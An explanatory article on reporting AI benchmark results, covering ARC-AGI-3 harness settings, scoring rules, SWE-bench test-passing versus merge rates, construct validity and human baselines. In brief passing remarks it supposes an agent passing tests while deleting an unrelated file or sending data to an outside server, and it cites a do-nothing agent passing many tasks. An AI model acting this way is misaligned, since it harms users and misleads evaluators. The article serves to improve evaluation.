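# What an AI benchmark report should state: a checklist for capability claims, scope, baselines, sampling and failure transcripts

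## One published score and the parts it is made of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that build AI models run benchmarks on them and publish the results, usually as one percentage per model. Other people rely on those percentages when they choose a product, fund a project or decide whether a model is fit for release. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list five things that affect the percentage: the model, the software that runs the test, the effort and money spent on getting a good performance, the particular tasks in the sample, and whether information about the answers had leaked to the model. They observe that leaderboards publish only the model and the score.

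On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% under one set-up, the Standard harness, and 99.9% under another, the Provider Adapter harness. Both figures are correct, and they differ because of parts of the measurement that a bare percentage leaves out. ARC Prize has published enough of the record to examine those parts one at a time, in the order in which they act.

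### The game and the player

An item is a single task in a benchmark. In ARC-AGI-3, each item is a small video game, or "environment". The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn, the player presses one of at most five keys, selects undo, or clicks a cell. Nothing moves while the player thinks. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

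Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to press things, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning, and then win. The designers kept out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so that a model trained on most of the internet should gain little from that training. The player may still rely on a sense that objects persist, that things fall, and that some things on the screen act with a purpose.

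The games are meant to measure a capability that nobody can observe directly, which measurement theorists call a construct. ARC Prize calls this one agentic intelligence and divides it into exploring, building a model of the surroundings, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a plan. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects its construct, and a well-built game doesn't guarantee it.

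Next comes the model, and a name is not enough to identify it. Astra runs at several levels of reasoning effort, meaning roughly how much it works through a problem before it answers, and ARC Prize tested six of them under each harness:

| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
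| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in both harness and effort level. At max effort, the Standard harness scores 62.7% and the Provider Adapter scores 98.6%. At high effort, they score 54.8% and 99.9%. Changing the effort level moves the score by 45 points under the Standard harness and by about three under the Provider Adapter.

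It is easy to make small mistakes about settings. TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that OpenAI's draft announcement for the press gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, and the published version gave a higher one. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% in the max row, so OpenAI may only have switched to another row. TNW also found that Chollet gave the Standard figure as 66% in a post, while his foundation's table lists 62.7%.

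### Scaffold and harness

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, distinguish two layers of software around a model. The scaffold is the set of tools, prompts and feedback loops that lets a model act as an agent, working step by step toward a goal. The harness runs the evaluation by presenting the items, calling the model, tracking the environment's state and handling grading. They add that the boundary between the two is unclear in practice.

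ARC Prize uses "harness" for both the software that connects a model to its games and any scaffold built for those games. When ARC Prize wrote in its technical report that the official leaderboard would use no harness at all, it meant no such scaffold. Software still had to show each frame to the model and pass each action back.

ARC Prize had hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested those scaffolds on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a scaffold from Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such scaffolds carry their builders' insight into particular games, which it did not set out to measure. So it gave every model the same short prompt, telling it that it was playing a game, that it should win, that the last action in its reply would take effect, and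 that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

That carry-over is most of the model's memory under the Standard harness. The model chooses what to write in its visible notes, which are kept throughout the game, but its hidden reasoning is not carried forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work. In the terms of Kirgis and colleagues, this is mainly a difference in scaffold, although both setups are called harnesses.

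OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same model with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was running the benchmark both ways, and it has promised to publish both results, with labels, from now on.

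ARC Prize thinks the two set-ups measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under one minimal interface. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it, and TNW points out that any developer can call those features. That seems right, and it means problems arise only when people compare a score from one set-up with a score from the other. The comparison that spread right after the launch did this, setting Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW had printed it too, but later corrected it. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

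### The budget

The elicitation budget is the attempts, tokens, money, time and tuning that evaluators spend to get a model's best performance. ARC Prize's testing policy sets part of this budget. Each score comes from a single run, and the model gets no extra tools, such as web search or code execution, unless the published configuration lists them.

The same policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a note that it shows only systems below that cost. All twelve Astra runs cost more, the cheapest by over $7,000. ARC Prize doesn't explain the exception in its post. Across the 55 games in the scored set, the 62.7% run cost about $475 a game and the 99.9% run about $342. For comparison, the foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

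Under the Standard harness, the max setting was also the cheapest of the six. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but it may be because a model that works out a game early needs fewer turns, and every turn costs money.

According to the technical report, ARC Prize also stops a model on any level once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline for that level. A human baseline is the measured performance of stated people on the same items under stated conditions, and here it is also used to calculate the score.

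### From actions to one percentage

The grader determines whether an answer counts as correct. It can be a test, a matching rule, a person or another model. In ARC-AGI-3, it is the game's own code, which registers when the player reaches the winning state and counts the actions taken. Because no person or model judges the result, there is little room for dispute about whether a level was won.

Winning does not earn full marks, however. Let *h* be the human baseline for a level and *a* the number of actions the model took. The level score is

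(*h* / *a*)²

A model that finishes a level in as many actions as the baseline scores 100% for that level. It scores 25% if it needs twice as many actions, 1% if it needs ten times as many, and 0% if it doesn't finish. ARC Prize squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions so that wasteful play lowers the score more than the plain ratio would. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so computation between moves doesn't change the score.

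A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Later levels count more because a player can sometimes finish the early ones by luck. In a game of six levels, the weights add up to 21. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first five levels and takes twice the baseline on the sixth. Its game score is (15 + 6 × 0.25) / 21, or 78.6%. If it had not finished the sixth level, it could have scored at most 15/21, or 71.4%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

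Astra's 62.7% is an average score, not the share of games it won. A model that finished every game with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 62.7%, and so would one that played like a typical human finisher on five games in eight and got nowhere in the rest. ARC Prize's comments suggest something closer to the second case. It writes that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then play within the human range. Item-level results, which give the outcome for each game separately, could show which case better describes Astra, but the post does not give them for the 55 scored games.

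ARC Prize's published rules are inconsistent about how much credit a model can earn for beating the baseline. The text of the technical report and ARC Prize's online documentation cap the score for each level at 115%, but the equation in the report caps the ratio *h*/*a* at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. If a model in the six-level game beats the baseline by enough to reach either cap on the first five levels, then takes double the baseline on the last, its game score is 89.3% with the 115% cap and the maximum of 100% with the equation. Anyone who wants to recompute a score near the top of the scale needs to know which rule the code follows.

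A level finished at the action limit, five times the baseline, is worth only 4%, so ARC Prize reasons that stopping a run there loses almost nothing. That reasoning holds for the level in question, but less well for the later levels, which count for more and which a stopped player never sees.

### What else is on record

ARC Prize writes that, by the benchmark's own measure, Astra has matched and surpassed people in action efficiency. At max effort in the Provider Adapter harness, the model needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and definite goals, and ARC Prize writes that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. OpenAI's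 launch page quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, on the 96% and on "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but the quotation does not mention which harness produced the result.

The human baseline comes from members of the public tested in person in San Francisco. In 90-minute sessions, they saw each game only once and had about 20 minutes to play it, with a hard limit of 30. Each participant received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. The technical report gives the number of participants as 486, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from the same month, gives it as 458.

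ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, a claim that should be reported with its definition. A game qualified if at least two people, out of about ten, finished it unaided. By the foundation's figures, 145 of 342 plays (42%) of the 25 public games ended in a solve. The baseline for each level is the median action count among people who completed it (the higher of the two middle counts when the number of people is even). People who got stuck are excluded, so "human parity" means parity with a typical successful player.

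Astra's scores come from the 55 games in the semi-private set. ARC Prize keeps this held-out set unpublished so that nobody can train a model on it. Another 55 games are fully private and are used for a prize competition, and 25 public games show what the benchmark is like. The technical report defines beating ARC-AGI-3 as human-level efficiency averaged over all private environments, and Astra's scores cover half of those.

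To test a company's model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to the company's servers, and it acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. Leakage can lead to contamination, which means that answer information reaches a model by some route other than the capability being claimed. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree to retain no data, and it plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Replacing or adding items after a benchmark's first release is called a refresh. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records new versions of at least three public games on April 14. Whether the semi-private set has been refreshed since launch is not stated.

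ARC Prize also changed the scoring rule on that April date. At launch in March, the baseline was the second-best human on each level, and no level could earn more than 100%. The foundation found that in at least one level, a lucky early choice decided who could reach the minimum number of actions. It also found that a player who beat the baseline on almost every level could still miss the full score because of one weak level. It moved the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. In a hypothetical level where the second-best person took 10 actions, the median person 15 and a model 30, the new baseline would raise the model's score from 11% to 25% without any change in how it played.

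The launch scores were so low that the shift was small. The March version of the technical report ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%. The April version ranks Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and lists Gemini at 0.40%. The difference is negligible next to 62.7%, but it changed which company's model came first, and people still cite both 0.37% and 0.50% as "the best score at launch".

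A transcript is the full record of one run: the input, what the model wrote, its tool calls and errors, its final answer and the grading decision. ARC Prize's results pages include replays that show a model's game move by move. The Astra replays it discusses come from the public games s5i5, wa30 and tu93. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* likewise takes its scores from the semi-private set and its replays from the public one. Publishing replays from the semi-private set would reveal the secret games. As a result, outsiders can study how Astra plays but can't check the runs that were scored.

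It is unclear how well the public games stand in for the non-public ones. The technical report describes them as easier than the private games, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. The Provider Adapter leaves a further gap, because even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the harness preserves.

In its post on Astra, ARC Prize does not state the dated version of the model, the token limit, a margin of error for either score, whether the fivefold action limit applied, or whether OpenAI had trained Astra on games resembling these. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form in which "unknown" is a valid entry. An entry of "not stated" can likewise help readers distinguish facts that someone checked from those that everyone assumed.

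The same inquiry can be put to any published score, in seven questions:

1. What capability does the publisher claim on the strength of the score?
2. What does the publisher exclude from that claim?
3. With whom did the evaluators compare the model, and under what conditions did those people work?
4. At what budget did the model reach the score: which version and settings, which scaffold and harness, how many attempts, how much money and time?
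5. On which sample of items did it run, and how far might the score move with a different one?
6. How fresh are the items, and by what routes could their answers have reached the model?
7. What record of the runs exists, including the failed ones, and who may read it?

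## The capability claimed and what lies outside it

Publishers usually name a capability in a word or two, such as reasoning, coding or safety, but the score comes from a much narrower test. GSM8K, a benchmark from 2021, was meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of short grade-school math word problems, and an answer counts as correct if its final number matches the stored one. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) call GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math questions, but they want more clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning.

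To measure a capability, a benchmark's builders define it, choose tasks to represent it, decide what counts as success, and gather evidence that the score rises and falls with the capability. The score can't support conclusions about anything left out of the definition, the tasks or the success criterion.

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark papers take these steps. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and an automatic filter cut these to 522, and 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. For each paper, one expert filled in a questionnaire on the phenomenon (their word for the construct), the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second expert independently repeated the work on 46 of the papers, which gives some idea of how reliable the answers are. The review doesn't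 cover benchmarks that companies release outside these conferences.

### Naming the capability

A definition of a capability should let a reader decide whether a given task falls under it. The word "reasoning" alone is too vague for this, since it could cover both solving a logic puzzle and planning a week of meals. A report should define the capability in a sentence or two, specify which definition it uses if researchers disagree, list the component skills, and identify the parts that the benchmark doesn't cover. Where there is no consensus, Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what the capability excludes. For example, repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning.

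The GSM8K paper attributes the difficulty of its problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The paper's own model used a calculator because arithmetic was a third possible source of error. The score doesn't separate reading from reasoning, so a model with a low score could be weak at either.

The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers define the phenomenon they set out to measure. They rated 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many definitions in use or no clear one. In 61.2% of papers, the phenomenon combines several abilities, which makes a single average harder to interpret.

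These shares are less reliable than the decimals suggest. When two experts independently judged whether a paper defined its phenomenon, they agreed 54% of the time, and two people flipping coins would agree about half the time. They agreed 49% of the time on whether the definition was contested, a question with three possible answers. The questionnaire may have been unclear, or many papers may come so close to defining their phenomenon that experts can't tell whether they did. Either way, we can safely conclude that missing and disputed definitions are common, but we can't be very confident about the exact shares.

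### Tasks that stand for it

The tasks in a benchmark are a small selection of those that fit the capability's definition. A report should describe the full range of such tasks, explain how the builders chose from it, and identify any part that no task covers.

Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the papers in their review relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking items from whatever datasets are easy to get. The share that relied on it in part is unclear. The results section lists "another 27.0%", which would make the total about 39%, but the recommendations give the total as 27.0%. The experts agreed less about sampling than about almost any other topic.

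The review gives a good example of how choosing problems for convenience can leave unintended gaps in a benchmark. AIME is a math competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. If a benchmark reuses those problems, its score can't be used to predict how a model will handle large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

Benchmarks can omit whole topics in the same way. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities listed under the European Union's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the law, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No questions concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. A model could therefore do well on every public benchmark in that collection without being tested for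 either.

Tasks also differ in how closely they resemble real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain request. About 41% used at least some invented tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. An invented task can still be a good test, but the report needs to justify why success on it should carry over to other tasks.

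### What counts as success

A capability claim includes its success criterion, because finishing a task and getting part of the way are different abilities. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks carried out on a computer, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%. The first score counts only tasks completed in full and the second includes partial credit, so they can't be used to compare the models. Suppose a model attempts ten five-step tasks, finishes two, and completes four steps in each of the others. The same runs score 20% for full completion and 84% with partial credit. An office that wants work done unattended needs the full-completion figure, but partial credit may matter more if a person will finish the job.

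Even a criterion that looks strict can reward the wrong behavior. Caban cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Checking for this with a do-nothing agent takes little effort, and a report can print the result next to the real score.

If people or models grade the answers, the report should also state how well the graders agree with each other. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so 26 in 55 is not an estimate for the whole field. When a fixed program does all the grading, as in ARC-AGI-3, its rule needs to match what readers mean by success.

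SWE-bench Verified has had this kind of check. The benchmark is built from 500 problems that users or developers had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. In the set-up described by Epoch AI, a research organization, the model receives the report of a problem (the "issue") and the code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code (a "patch"). A program then runs two sets of tests. The old code fails the first set, which the patched code should pass if the problem is fixed. The old code passes the second set, which the patched code should also pass if the patch hasn't broken something else.

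In a real project, even when a patch passes the tests, a maintainer responsible for the project still reads it and decides whether to merge it, or add it to the main version. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often maintainers' decisions differ from the test results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 patches written by five models. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they gave a reason for each rejection.

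Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so an approval rate of 34% would become 50%.

After this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. On average, the models' pass rate on the automated tests was 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rate and 35 points higher than their unadjusted one. METR also tried a looser criterion, counting any patch that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to acceptable, but the scores were still only about half the test scores.

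Some patches that passed the tests didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude 4 Opus, the test score rose solidly but the merge rate hardly rose. Many patches went from failing the tests to passing them but falling short on code quality alone.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer normally would, and that better prompting might fix many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, which made the reviews less realistic, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share may well be different now. The distinction between passing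 the tests and being fit to merge should still hold, and the score on one can't be inferred from the score on the other.

### Evidence that the score follows the capability

A benchmark with a plausible definition, sensible tasks and a reasonable criterion can still measure something other than the intended capability, so its builders need evidence that it measures what they claim. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of papers offered some argument for their benchmark's construct validity, and 35.2% compared its results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena. They also credit 31.2% with a comparison to a more realistic setting, but only 23 entries in their appendix's tally record an actual comparison between benchmark results and results from such a setting. In 119 cases, the reviewers had judged the benchmark to be realistic already.

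Comparing benchmarks with one another can provide evidence of what they measure. Two benchmarks that measure the same capability should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity), while the rankings should differ more if the benchmarks measure different capabilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. It grouped the benchmarks by what they were claimed to measure, using labels such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal and bias.

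They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best models barely differed from the middling ones. On the other four, the ranking depended on whether models followed the answer format. In one of these, the researchers' prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two-word answers, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

For each pair among the remaining 48, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

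ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on the other. Two identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Except for summarization, the capability benchmarks ranked models similarly even when their labels differed. A "reasoning" benchmark, for example, gave about the same ranking as a "knowledge" benchmark. With summarization excluded, the average correlation between two benchmarks with the same capability label was no higher than between two with different labels (the difference rounds to 0.00).

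Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less than capability benchmarks did, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior also correlated slightly more with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, but the average difference was only 0.04, too small to support a strong conclusion.

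One pair of labels worked as intended. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. The average correlation between the two was −0.42, with scores arranged so that higher is better on both. Models that are better at declining harmful requests tend to be worse at accepting harmless ones, so a report that gives only the refusal score leaves out how often the model wrongly declines harmless requests.

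Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers, using a model from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted the formula once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark, then checked which version better predicted answers they had held back. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Using separate abilities improved AUC by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark was labeled reasoning and the other knowledge, less than the average of 0.016 when both were labeled reasoning. For refusal and over-refusal, the improvement was 0.062.

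The result from Desai and colleagues means that a company with high scores on both reasoning and knowledge benchmarks has not shown that its model has two distinct strengths. It does not establish that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, which makes all the rankings more similar, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor.

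#### The influence of the answer format

Benchmark scores can also be similar because of how the questions are posed and graded. Among the benchmarks for gender and racial bias, the average correlation between scores was 0.72 higher for different groups on the same benchmark than for the same group on different benchmarks. A score labeled "gender bias" therefore depended more on the benchmark than on gender.

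The researchers then tested whether a shared format or a shared label better predicted that reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would produce similar rankings. When they sorted the benchmarks into three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a stored one, and free answers graded by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they used only two formats, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and label had no positive effect.

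That second comparison calls for some caution because all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a language model as grader and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do, so grouping the benchmarks by format gives nearly the same groups as grouping them by label. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test in SG-Bench, is more informative. SG-Bench also has a free-text refusal test, but the multiple-choice version ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the free-text refusal tests. A report should therefore state the answer format as part of the claim, and ideally give results in a second format.

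#### A bias score that follows reasoning

BBQ is a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just be bad at detecting when a passage leaves out the answer.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation strength was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. As a check, they applied the same test to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and found that it clearly correlates more strongly with benchmarks that share its label than with reasoning benchmarks.

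BBQ also produces a bias score, but publishers more often report accuracy. In the release documents that the researchers examined, BBQ was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. If a newer model has higher accuracy on BBQ, it may be less biased, or it may be equally biased but better at reasoning.

The same paper cautions that weak agreement is a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not proof that it is invalid. Two bias benchmarks may disagree because one is bad, or because they define bias in different but reasonable ways. A useful measure can also combine parts that have little to do with one another. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up five separate signs that don't need to rise and fall together for the total to be useful. The findings held up fairly well over time, with eight of the nine main results appearing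 both in models released before October 2024 and in later ones. However, every benchmark in the study asks for a single reply, so the results don't show how benchmarks for agents would compare.

### Writing the claim with its exclusions

Claims in benchmark papers rarely go beyond the papers' own definitions. Bean and colleagues' reviewers found exceptions in only 18 of about 450 entries, and this was one of the questions on which two experts usually agreed. Companies and journalists probably stretch the claims later, when they quote the score without the definition. It is therefore worth publishing the claim in a form that other people can repeat with its limits attached.

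"The model can do software engineering" is a typical claim to rewrite. SWE-bench Verified is a natural source of evidence for it, since, as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite it. Suppose that a model solves 350 of its 500 issues. The claim that this result supports is roughly the following:

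> The named model version, run with the named settings and scaffold, wrote patches that passed the benchmark's tests for 350 of 500 reported issues (70%) from 12 open-source Python projects. It had one attempt per issue and was given the issue and the code as it stood before the fix.

The exclusions then follow from comparing this sentence with the broad claim it replaces:

| | What the score covers | What lies outside the claim |
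|---|---|---|
| Domain | 12 established open-source projects | private company code, new products, system design |
| Language | Python | other programming languages |
| Tools | those in the named scaffold | other tools, live systems, colleagues to consult |
| Task length | single issues, often with short fixes | projects that take weeks |
| Quality | passing the tests | code that maintainers would merge |
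| Reliability | one attempt per issue | how often a repeat attempt would also succeed |
| Safety | the final patch | what the agent did while producing it |

Each row can change a decision. In METR's sample, the human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average. An earlier METR study looked at work that averaged more than 500 lines, and the benchmark gives no direct evidence about changes of that size. The safety row matters because the tests check only the patched code. A patch could still pass if the agent deleted an unrelated file on the test machine or sent data to an outside server.

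For agents that talk to people, the language row has to cover human language too. Caban describes a study that tested an agent on retail customer-service tasks with users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. A single success rate measured mostly on Standard American English speakers would not have shown this difference.

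A workable rule is to list the untested abilities that a reasonable reader would assume from the name of the capability, since a list of everything untested would be endless and unhelpful. Someone who reads "software engineering" will assume that the model can write maintainable code and probably that it can handle some tasks that take more than a few hours. If the benchmark didn't test these abilities, the report should say so.

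The report should also separate what nobody tested from what the model tried and failed. "We did not test long projects" and "The model completed 10% of long projects" both limit the claim, but only the second is evidence of a weakness. Some evidence now exists on code quality in SWE-bench Verified, though it covers only older models and three of the projects. A publisher could cite it where the report excludes code quality from the claim, or repeat the maintainers' review with the new model.

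Even the narrow claim has some error, because the benchmark contains flawed items and a different choice of issues would give a different percentage. Readers can still use it. A team that maintains a mature Python library learns something directly relevant, and a company that builds medical devices in another language can see that it needs more evidence.

### Prediction without a defined construct

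One objection is that a benchmark can be useful even if nobody can say what it measures. If models that score higher reliably save a company more time, the company may not care whether the score reflects "reasoning", "knowledge" or some unnamed mixture. This view is compatible with measurement theory. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists predictive validity, which is how well an evaluation predicts later outcomes, separately from construct validity.

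Desai and colleagues' results give the objection some support. Capability benchmarks rank models similarly, so a buyer who wants a generally strong model could use almost any benchmark, whatever its label. METR also doesn't dispute that benchmarks are useful for comparing models.

Predictions also need evidence about the outcome that people care about. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, which surprised METR and other experts. The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, and many of these experts had evidently expected good scores to mean that developers would save time. The study is old by now, and a newer one might find something different, but nobody could learn that from the benchmark score alone.

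A benchmark score can also stop predicting an outcome it once predicted. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers try to improve on the same popular benchmark, their methods gradually become fitted to that task. Scores can then rise faster than the outcome. If the construct is defined, researchers can write new tasks for the same capability and check whether the improvement carries over. Otherwise, they have to wait for enough new outcomes to see that the old relationship no longer holds.

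A publisher can reasonably claim that benchmark scores predict an outcome without claiming that they measure an underlying ability, provided that it states the prediction claim in full. The claim should name the outcome, the people and kind of work involved, the models and dates the evidence covers, and how closely the scores and outcomes matched. "Among these 20 models, those with higher scores saved our support staff more time in spring 2026" would be a good claim if the data supported it. The publisher wouldn't need a theory of intelligence to make this claim, but couldn't use it to conclude that a model reasons well.

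## The human baseline

A benchmark score alone doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than a person at the same work. To find out, evaluators have to give people the same tasks, and most don't. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 146 entries had a human baseline and 305 had none.

The baselines that do exist are often weak. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of them, all from evaluations of large general-purpose models. They drew on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, including how psychologists, economists and political scientists measure differences between groups of people, to recommend how to design, run and report a baseline. They condensed these recommendations into a checklist, applied it to the studies, and found that most of the comparisons weren't very trustworthy. Typical faults, according to the paper's summary for lay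 readers, were that too few people took the test or that the people and the models were doing different tasks.

### Who took the test, and under what conditions

A report that claims a model is "better than humans" has to state which humans. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) does this well. Its baseline comes from 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, who had finished their psychiatry training but were not yet licensed. They answered the same 1,737 test questions as the models, with six students per question and about 35 questions per student. The baseline is the average share of students who chose the reference answer. A model that scores higher is better than a typical student of this kind at choosing answers, but it may still be worse than a practicing psychiatrist.

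For claims about general intelligence, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The same sample would set a very low bar for specialist work. Most adults can't program a graphics chip, so a model could easily beat their average without being any use to an engineer.

*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, uses specialists instead. Its 24 testers had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They then had the same computing power and time as the AI systems, and Opus 4.8 wrote the code for both. The testers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. With this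 setup, a difference in results should mostly reflect research judgment rather than coding speed.

People rarely have time to answer every item, but a sample is enough if the models' scores come from the same items. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark of listening skills with about 6,000 items, gave people a random sample of 640. Each of the 24 participants answered 100 questions, and every item received two to five answers. For the comparison, *RAIL* recalculated the models' scores on those 640 items, using the same averaging method.

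ARC Prize's older figures compare people and a model on different tasks. When it launched the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, ARC Prize (2025) published a table in which an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, and people averaged 64.2%. According to a note below the table, the people had worked on the public tasks and the model on the semi-private ones. The model may well have been better than the average person, but part of the 11.5-point gap could come from one set being harder than the other.

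### The ARC-AGI-2 panel

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The launch table lists two human scores, 60% for the panel average and 100% for "at least 2 humans".

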